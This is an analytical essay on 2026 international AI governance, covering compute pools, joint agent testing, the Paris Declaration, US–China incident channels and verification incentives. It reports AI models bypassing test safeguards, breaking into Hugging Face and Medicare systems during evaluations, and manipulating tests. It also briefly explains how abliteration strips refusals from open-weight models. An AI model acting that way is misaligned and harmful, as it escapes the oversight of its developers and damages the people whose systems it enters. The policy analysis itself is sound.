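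More than 250 representatives of governments, companies and research bodies attended the summit, 谭 (2026) reported in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. They proposed regional pools of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that most AI runs on) to give every country at least some computing power. Governments, companies and charities would provide the pools together. Xinhua reported no size, budget or location for them. The summit also called for more investment in the AI capacity of poorer countries, and UN Secretary-General Guterres has proposed a global fund for the same purpose (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

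None of this is binding. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military AI off the agenda. Gill described the risk framework that Guterres wants as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not as a treaty or regulation.

A regional pool could be useful without being large. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a thousand would cost about $30 million, plus buildings and power. Adapting an open-weight model with 70 billion weights to a country's language, using a billion tokens of text, would take 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹, or 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual formula. A thousand busy chips could do that in about 18 minutes, but they would need eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Such a pool would give its members a lot of practical benefit and almost no chance of building a frontier model, which is roughly what a government should want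 if it offers benefits in return for limits. The operator could also cap the size of each job and record who ran it.

The month before the summit, Nigeria had proposed a more ambitious version, in which African countries would combine their computing resources for work too large for any of them alone (Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*). By contrast, a new American programme will supply AI cloud services to the Philippines and Malaysia, and includes a $1 billion data centre in Brunei, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* on the day of the summit. Its customers get computing power from a single supplier without first having to reach an agreement with their neighbours.

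Regional pools would still depend partly on the United States. Nearly all the suitable chips are American designs, and November's export rule (Tanner, *US tightens AI chip exports to data centres in SEA and Brazil*) might require a pool in Brazil or much of South-East Asia to get American permission to open.

### What governments test together

Governments have made the most progress on sharing tests. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation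 science*). The United Kingdom coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has no inspectors and no power to stop a release. Its members have run joint exercises, mostly to find out whether different institutes can test the same model and get the same results. In the first, they ran one model through two testing programs. In the second, they compared how well models followed safety rules in several languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)).

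The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes about 1,500 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave these tasks to two models in nine languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Human reviewers and two other AI models judged whether the agents had behaved safely.

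One model passed about 57 per cent of the tasks in its best language, and the other passed about 35 per cent in its best. An earlier exercise had produced pass rates of around 99 per cent, but it tested different models, and on conversation, so the comparison is only suggestive. The models did slightly better in English than in the other languages overall, but worse on some tasks. A UN scientific panel has since warned that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many smaller languages. These results don't contradict that warning, because most of the nine languages tested have tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text online.

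The most important result for agreed limits is that the two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. No government could enforce a rule that agents must behave safely 95 per cent of the time with a grader that is wrong about a quarter of the time. Human reviewers are slower, and scarce in some languages.

A separate group tested the hacking skills of two open-weight models. One model's accuracy fell when the testers raised its "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random, while the other's hardly changed. Faults in the test computers affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have understated their abilities. UK AISI disclosed these problems, since finding them was the purpose of the exercise. But the institutes kept the models' names secret, so no customer or regulator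 could act on the scores.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first common guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells testers to decide in advance what they are measuring, to grade every model by the same rules, and to check automated grading against human judgement on a sample. They can vary the prompt between models, and should give each model the prompt that suits it best when the aim is to find out the most it can do.

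The guidance is sound but narrow. It covers automated tests of ability that somebody else has already designed. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how a model tends to behave, trials of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and how to interpret the results. Most of the red lines that campaigners propose depend on these things. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members intend to work on agents next. Governments made further commitments on testing in the Paris Declaration, which the next section covers.

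Even a finished testing method would only supply measurements. France's institute, in advice that UK AISI summarises, tells testers to establish first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. Nobody can yet answer those questions for international limits, because governments have not agreed on what any result should lead to.

### Limits in return for benefits

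Many of these proposals rest on an exchange like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state accepts limits and inspection, and in return gets chips, access to models or help in using them. Belfield proposes that an international agency certify each country's rules for frontier training, and that only certified countries be allowed to import the most advanced chips. The draft treaty on superintelligence offers its members chips on similar terms.

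A small country has more reason to accept such an offer than a leading one. As a rough illustration, suppose that having frontier AI is worth 100 to a state. A small country has a 5 per cent chance of developing it alone and would spend 10 on the attempt, so the attempt is worth 5 − 10 = −5. It gives up nothing by promising not to try, and any share of the benefits is a gain. A leading country has a 90 per cent chance and would spend 20, so the same promise means giving up 90 − 20 = 70. It should refuse unless it expects the shared benefits and greater safety from the agreement to be worth at least 70 in total.

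The United States and China already have most of the computing power and the best models, so a pool has little to offer them. They would accept limits on themselves mainly out of fear of the technology or of each other. Benefit-sharing can persuade other countries not to start dangerous projects or host a company that wants to escape the rules. That is useful, and would be more so if frontier models became cheap to train. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty does roughly the same thing, and its limits fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons.

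The exchange also depends on the form the benefits take. If members use the models remotely, the supplier can cut off a country that breaks its promises, which helps enforce the limits, but it can also do so over a trade dispute. Abecassis and colleagues see this dependence on the supplier as a main reason for bridge powers to build their own models. If members receive copies of the weights, they depend less on the supplier, but it can no longer withdraw the benefits. Belfield would allow copies only for licensed organisations under monitoring, as nuclear inspectors monitor reactor fuel. Weights are much easier to copy than reactor fuel, so the monitoring would have to be very good.

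At Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a government that buys AI services should be able to shut off a model in an emergency, and agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. allAfrica quotes her as calling this "a condition of the sale". Even without computing power to pool, small countries could probably win terms like these more easily if they bargained as a group.

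Biodiversity agreements have given countries a share of the benefits in return for access to genetic resources, and Belfield suggests that poorer countries may be able to offer text and data for training AI in a similar exchange. Developers have already collected most of what is public, though, so this is a weak bargaining position except for languages with little text online.

### Objections to building together

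Pooling can spread dangerous knowledge. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, passed secrets from the wartime atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union, and each additional partner in an AI laboratory creates another opportunity for spying. Belfield replies that American guards would protect the clusters, and that security at today's companies is weak. In 2024 none of them met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, which is meant to protect against criminal gangs and disloyal staff. He ranks an allied project as more secure than a private one but less secure than a purely national one, which seems right.

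The security would burden staff, who might face checks on their finances and private lives, need permission to travel, and work in windowless rooms without their phones. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract researchers who dislike secretive companies, but many of those researchers would dislike these working conditions more. Shared computing and testing carry less risk. A regional pool running open-weight models reveals little beyond what anyone can already download, and Canada's institute advises testers to publish their methods but withhold dangerous material.

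A joint laboratory would also concentrate power. Belfield concedes that his plan might reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one. He argues that rising costs are concentrating power anyway, and that several governments and companies would find it harder than a single leader to plan something reckless in secret. The second point is a fair argument for including allies, but it is weaker if one government makes the final decisions. Giving each member one vote, as CERN does, would spread control more widely, but the US government would be very unlikely to accept it.

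CERN's record also supports the complaint that joint projects are slow. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine started in 2008. The fastest builders have put up a frontier data centre in about four months. Abecassis and colleagues would let appointed managers act without waiting for every member, while Belfield would order chips a generation ahead. Both measures would help, but neither would make a public project as fast as a private one. The laboratory could take as long as safety requires if nobody else were allowed to train frontier models, but it would fall behind if companies carried on training them.

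The bridge powers' plan has this problem because it adds a competitor without slowing the others. Abecassis and colleagues reply that their partnership would have no shareholders to satisfy, could concentrate on reliability, and would give its members a stronger voice in negotiations on AI. But they also list stronger military capabilities and economic competitiveness among the benefits, and these are the usual reasons for racing. Their commitment to responsible development doesn't specify a test result or training size at which the partners would stop. The members could write such a limit into the founding agreement, which would be easier before they had spent $20 billion on a cluster.

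## What governments signed in 2026

Governments issued several joint texts about advanced AI in 2026, but none of those in the table sets a limit that an inspector could measure. They are mostly promises or requests to test models, warn one another of accidents and continue discussions.

| | Who took part | Main content | Measurable limit | Who would check | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
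| UN Global Dialogue, July | 170 countries | Discussion and a summary by the co-chairs | None | Nobody | There is nothing to breach |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | 22 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing, perhaps an international oversight body | Capability thresholds, still to be chosen | Perhaps the new body | The body could convene states |
| US–China statements, September | The two governments | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | None | Each government reports on itself | No agreed response |
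| Paris Declaration, November | Nine governments and nine companies | Common evaluation framework, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports | None | National authorities and independent evaluators | No penalty |

### Geneva and the Call for Control

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all UN members and limited to non-military AI. No government took on a new obligation at the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned there that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without a plan or consent, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). He wants the UN to be a place where states set priorities on safety, red lines, transparency and help for countries that lack computing power.

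Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the discussions on safety. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they argue that developers should release a new system only after independent testers have compared it with agreed thresholds. They would start from a common baseline drawn from existing documents, such as the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct for developers and the Seoul commitments of 2024. That would save time, but none of those documents contains a threshold that applies to every developer, and in Seoul each company promised to choose its own.

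Some governments wanted to move faster. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It opens with recent cases in which AI systems bypassed the safeguards on their tests and exploited vulnerabilities. Leaders from 20 countries had joined by the launch, including Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission. The number of countries has since reached 22. The United States and China have not signed.

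The proposed international body could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Even this modest power would require someone to choose the thresholds, and the body would have to find out when a model had crossed one. The two OpenAI models involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have crossed any sensible threshold for autonomous hacking. But they were still in testing, and they belonged to a company whose government has not joined the Call, so the body would have had to rely on OpenAI to come forward.

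The states that met would have some power. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and, in serious cases, have the model withdrawn from the European market. The Netherlands could withhold the chipmaking machines that only ASML produces. But using either power against an American company would start a trade dispute that few signatories want, and neither would remove a model from the developer's own servers.

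### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The French presidency published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes the full text and a list of signatories.

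The nine governments on the Dutch list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The day after the meeting, Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and including Sakana AI. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, took part, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

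The verbs in the declaration matter. Signatories "commit" to some things and only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others.

| Subject | What the signatories accept | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A commitment to a common framework for testing models and managing their risks | Which tests, what result is too high, and by what date |
| Safety standards | A commitment to "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise | What applies where an authority has set none |
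| Outside testers | Developers commit to support independent evaluation | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers commit to mechanisms for stopping models within their control, including in training and internal use | When they must use them |
| Incidents | A commitment to share information and build early-warning systems | What counts as serious |
| Whistleblowers | Governments commit to offer secure and confidential channels | What happens after a report |
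| Liability | Governments recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage | Who pays |
| Open-weight models | Developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards | Whether anyone has to prevent it |

The promise on shutdown is the most useful. It covers models in training and internal use, so it would apply to accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened before release. Many laws and company policies focus on a model's release to customers. But a developer can meet the promise by installing a shutdown switch, and the declaration specifies no test result that would require anyone to use it. The Seoul commitments were stricter on this point, because companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Google and Meta made that promise but have not signed the Paris text.

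"Strict compliance" also means less than it seems to, because each national authority would set its own standards or recognise someone else's, and the same model might pass in one signatory state and fail in another. Three of the most important signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, are based in a country that did not sign. They will have to comply with European standards in Europe in any case.

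The common evaluation framework is more promising because part of it exists. The declaration gives a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members had already finished shared guidance on automated tests in July. The United States belongs to that network, so American officials could help write the methods even though their government did not join the declaration. The framework is meant to cover loss of control, biological weapons and hacking, but the network's guidance so far leaves out much of what testers would need for these.

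The signatories also agreed to publish their results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools and the results of stress tests. But they have to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, and the declaration has no procedure for deciding what is sensitive. A government or company could therefore withhold the very results that show a dangerous ability. Withholding some of these results is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone grow a virus would itself be dangerous. A regulator could solve this by reading the full results in confidence and publishing only whether the model passed, but that would require a threshold for passing.

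CeSIA, one of the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, complained that the declaration cannot be enforced, Stanciuc reported. The text supports the complaint, since it sets no deadline, penalty or shared risk limit and gives nobody the job of reporting whether the signatories have kept their promises. In the declaration's defence, companies and governments that have agreed on how to test will find it easier to agree on a limit later. But the Seoul commitments had already made such a start two and a half years earlier, and since then governments have mainly improved the tests.

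### What Washington and Beijing agreed

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. After the first visit, Fudan University (2026) judged that the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries, and called the long-term prospects promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious about the new channels for consultation.

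American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held their first dialogue on AI within trade negotiations, during the eighth round of those talks. China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September in two sentences that gave no details of the discussion (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Then, at the end of Xi's visit, both governments issued statements with almost the same content. They had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents (both statements are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

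The American and Chinese statements use different names for the technology. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term AI. In this usage "super intelligence" means AI in general, not the far more powerful systems that the draft treaty would ban. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Yet China's State Council and foreign ministry both called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "artificial intelligence". The name matters less than the substance, but a treaty would have to define what it covers, and readers of the American text could reasonably think that the talks cover something much narrower.

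Bessent gave more detail about the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary did not mention testing or human control as topics for the talks (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

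Neither government has publicly explained what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He worries that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

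A channel could reduce that danger even if neither side is always honest. Suppose that AI agents from one country break into the other's systems 200 times, 100 times by accident and 100 times in deliberate attacks. Without a channel, the victim has to treat each break-in as equally likely to be either. Now suppose the first government reports 80 of the accidents, and also falsely reports 20 of the attacks as accidents.

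| | Accidents | Attacks | Chance that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Not reported | 20 | 80 | 20% |

A fifth of the reports are lies, so a reported incident is now four times as likely to be an accident as an attack. But an unreported incident is now more likely to be taken for an attack, and this includes the 20 accidents that nobody reported. The government may have failed to report those only because its own companies had not told it. This could easily happen. In June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Australia's government learnt of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A channel between Washington and Beijing would therefore need a domestic rule requiring developers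 to report to their own government within hours or days.

The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Wu found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but some experts considered the new working groups important. At the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

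Washington prefers narrower arrangements to global rules, as two agreements show. On 29 September the White House reached an accord with six American AI companies. No other government is a party to it, so it gives Beijing no way to check what those companies do. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, the Financial Times reported (EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026)). Like export controls on chips, this pact concerns who can obtain the technology, and it does not limit the models its members can build.

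### Why states want different limits

The American position follows from the country's lead in AI. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*), and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan is subtitled "Winning the Race". A government that believes this will want to limit its rival's hardware and will be reluctant to limit its own models. It can still gain from exchanging test methods and accident reports, which would give away little of its lead, and these are the subjects it has been willing to discuss.

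A cap on capability would restrict the leader first. Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones on average. If that is still the gap and both countries accepted a cap at the level of today's best American models, Chinese developers could keep improving for about seven months, until they caught up. A limit on computing power that held each country to its present stock of chips would instead make the large American advantage permanent and put China in roughly the position that the Soviet Union refused in 1946. So the two governments could agree about the danger and still want different limits.

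China's official documents fit this pattern. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for AI to stay under human control and opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold back other countries' development. No one has defined how to measure human control, so Beijing can call for it without letting anyone inspect its chips or models. Xi's appeal in Shenzhen may well be sincere, but China has not signed the Call or the Paris Declaration, through which it could have accepted outside testing in principle.

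The European Union has few frontier developers but a very large market, so it regulates products sold there, whoever makes them. It uses a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a regulator that can demand information. Exporting that approach through the Call would suit the EU well, because European companies would face the same tests as everyone else and most of the models above the threshold would be foreign.

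Britain wants principles that the largest powers might accept. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has one advantage over Paris for this purpose, since both the United States and China are members. But it works by consensus, and Trump's position in Shenzhen suggests that any text his government signs would contain no binding limit. The text might still include independent checks, because British and American institutes have tested models together before.

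States without frontier developers give up almost nothing by accepting limits on frontier training, as the last section's arithmetic showed. They care more about access and having a say. At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Mia Mottley of Barbados said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms (Xinhua), and the participants proposed regional pools of chips. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), the Finnish transport ministry saw the need to share AI's benefits more evenly as part of the summit's main message. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a trust fund, like the one that supports the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to pay for poorer countries to attend the UN talks. They also propose that a few countries test new rules together across borders, as financial regulators already do with new products.

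These groups divide differently over open-weight models. For a small country, such models are the cheapest route to AI. China makes most of the best ones and can use them to win users abroad. The American action plan encourages them too. Among the companies that signed in Paris, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish open-weight models and Hugging Face distributes them. That probably explains why the developers who signed the declaration only "acknowledge" the risk of "abliteration". To abliterate a model, someone compares its internal activity when it refuses a request with its activity when it complies, finds the direction in which the two differ, and edits the weights so that the activity can no longer move in that direction. The model then mostly stops refusing. This takes no large training run, so a compute threshold would not detect it. Only a limit on what a model can do, applied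 before release, would offer much protection, and none of the texts contains one.

Military AI is largely missing from these efforts. The UN Dialogue excludes it, the Bridgetown organisers left it off their agenda, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Paris text neither includes nor exempts military models. It promises oversight by national authorities, which in most countries means civilian regulators with no power over an army. The United States and China have a separate military memorandum, but it concerns crisis communication. Exempting military AI makes an agreement much easier to sign, but it would also let a government move a model that failed its tests into a defence laboratory and keep working on it there. Because the technology is dual-use, outsiders could not easily tell that this had happened.

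### Could an agreement work without trust?

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two countries could still agree on when to slow or pause AI development. She accepts that they will not soon agree on surveillance, censorship or military use, but thinks neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help cause a biological disaster. Her proposal leaves out shared values and any permanent limit on the speed of development. The two sides would agree in advance on signs that developers were approaching a dangerous ability faster than safeguards could keep up. If those signs appeared, specified steps in development would slow or pause before anyone reached that ability.

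This improves on the Call, where crossing a threshold might lead only to a meeting. It also deals with the complaint that red lines come too late. Wagman suggests several warning signs, some of which a rival could observe much more easily than others.

| Warning sign | Who could observe it |
|---|---|
| AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself | The developer, from its own records |
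| Models try to manipulate their tests in more sophisticated ways | Testers with close access to the model |
| Biological or hacking ability rises sharply | Testers with access to the model |
| Use of computing power grows unusually fast | Partly visible from outside, through satellites, electricity use and chip sales |
| Developers adopt methods that hide what their systems are doing | Evaluators inside the company |

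Without the developer's help, outsiders can see only the growth in computing power, which has become a poorer guide to ability as training has become more efficient. Wagman would have independent evaluators inside companies check the rest, but she recognises that this solves the problem within a laboratory, not between rivals. She writes that perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that keeping the agreement is the rational choice.

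Her condition can be written down. Let *G* be what a state gains if it cheats and nobody notices, *L* what it loses if others catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. Cheating is a bad bet when

p × L > (1 − p) × G.

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the loss from being caught is 20, inspectors need to catch only one cheat in three. If the gain is 100, because the winner of a race would dominate everyone else, and the loss is still 20, they need to catch five in six. If the gain stays at 100 but the loss rises to 500, they need to catch only one in six. So a pact between rivals can work with weak inspection if the penalties are heavy and the temptation is small. Wagman is right that trust matters less than the gain and the loss. But governments that talk of an AI race think the prize is enormous, and none of the texts signed in 2026 contains any penalty.

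Wagman also chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering. Through the FATF, states can put pressure on one another without a treaty. Its members, including the United States and China, assess one another's laws and banks against common standards, and the FATF publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere treat customers from a listed country with more suspicion, which makes its trade and borrowing more expensive, so governments usually work hard to get off the list.

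The method works best on countries that depend on foreign banks. In 2016 the assessors gave the United States their lowest grade for stopping people from hiding who owned a company, but it never appeared on a list. An AI pact would have the same weakness with its two most important members, the United States and China. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has fewer threats left, though it could offer to relax those controls in return for inspection. China could withhold little from American developers except materials such as rare earths, and that would also harm its own exporters.

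Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could slow even these. An agreed definition of a serious incident would fit this approach because it would expose no model weights or test scores. Each government could also see from real cases whether the other was using the definition.

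### One year for a common framework

At the end of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, with independent and credible oversight. He wants countries to have a shared understanding of new risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua). With reports of near misses, governments could learn from a model that almost escaped its test environment before any model does escape.

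Much of this overlaps with Paris, and Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said that the summit had also taken up the Call (Telecompaper). The deadline, 23 November 2027, is new. A year is very little time to negotiate inspections, since the group trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention has worked for four years on a text that would create no inspectorate. It is enough time to agree on what developers must report and how testers should measure a model. The independent oversight that Guterres wants would be harder to agree on, since the two governments with the most to inspect have so far agreed only to report on themselves.
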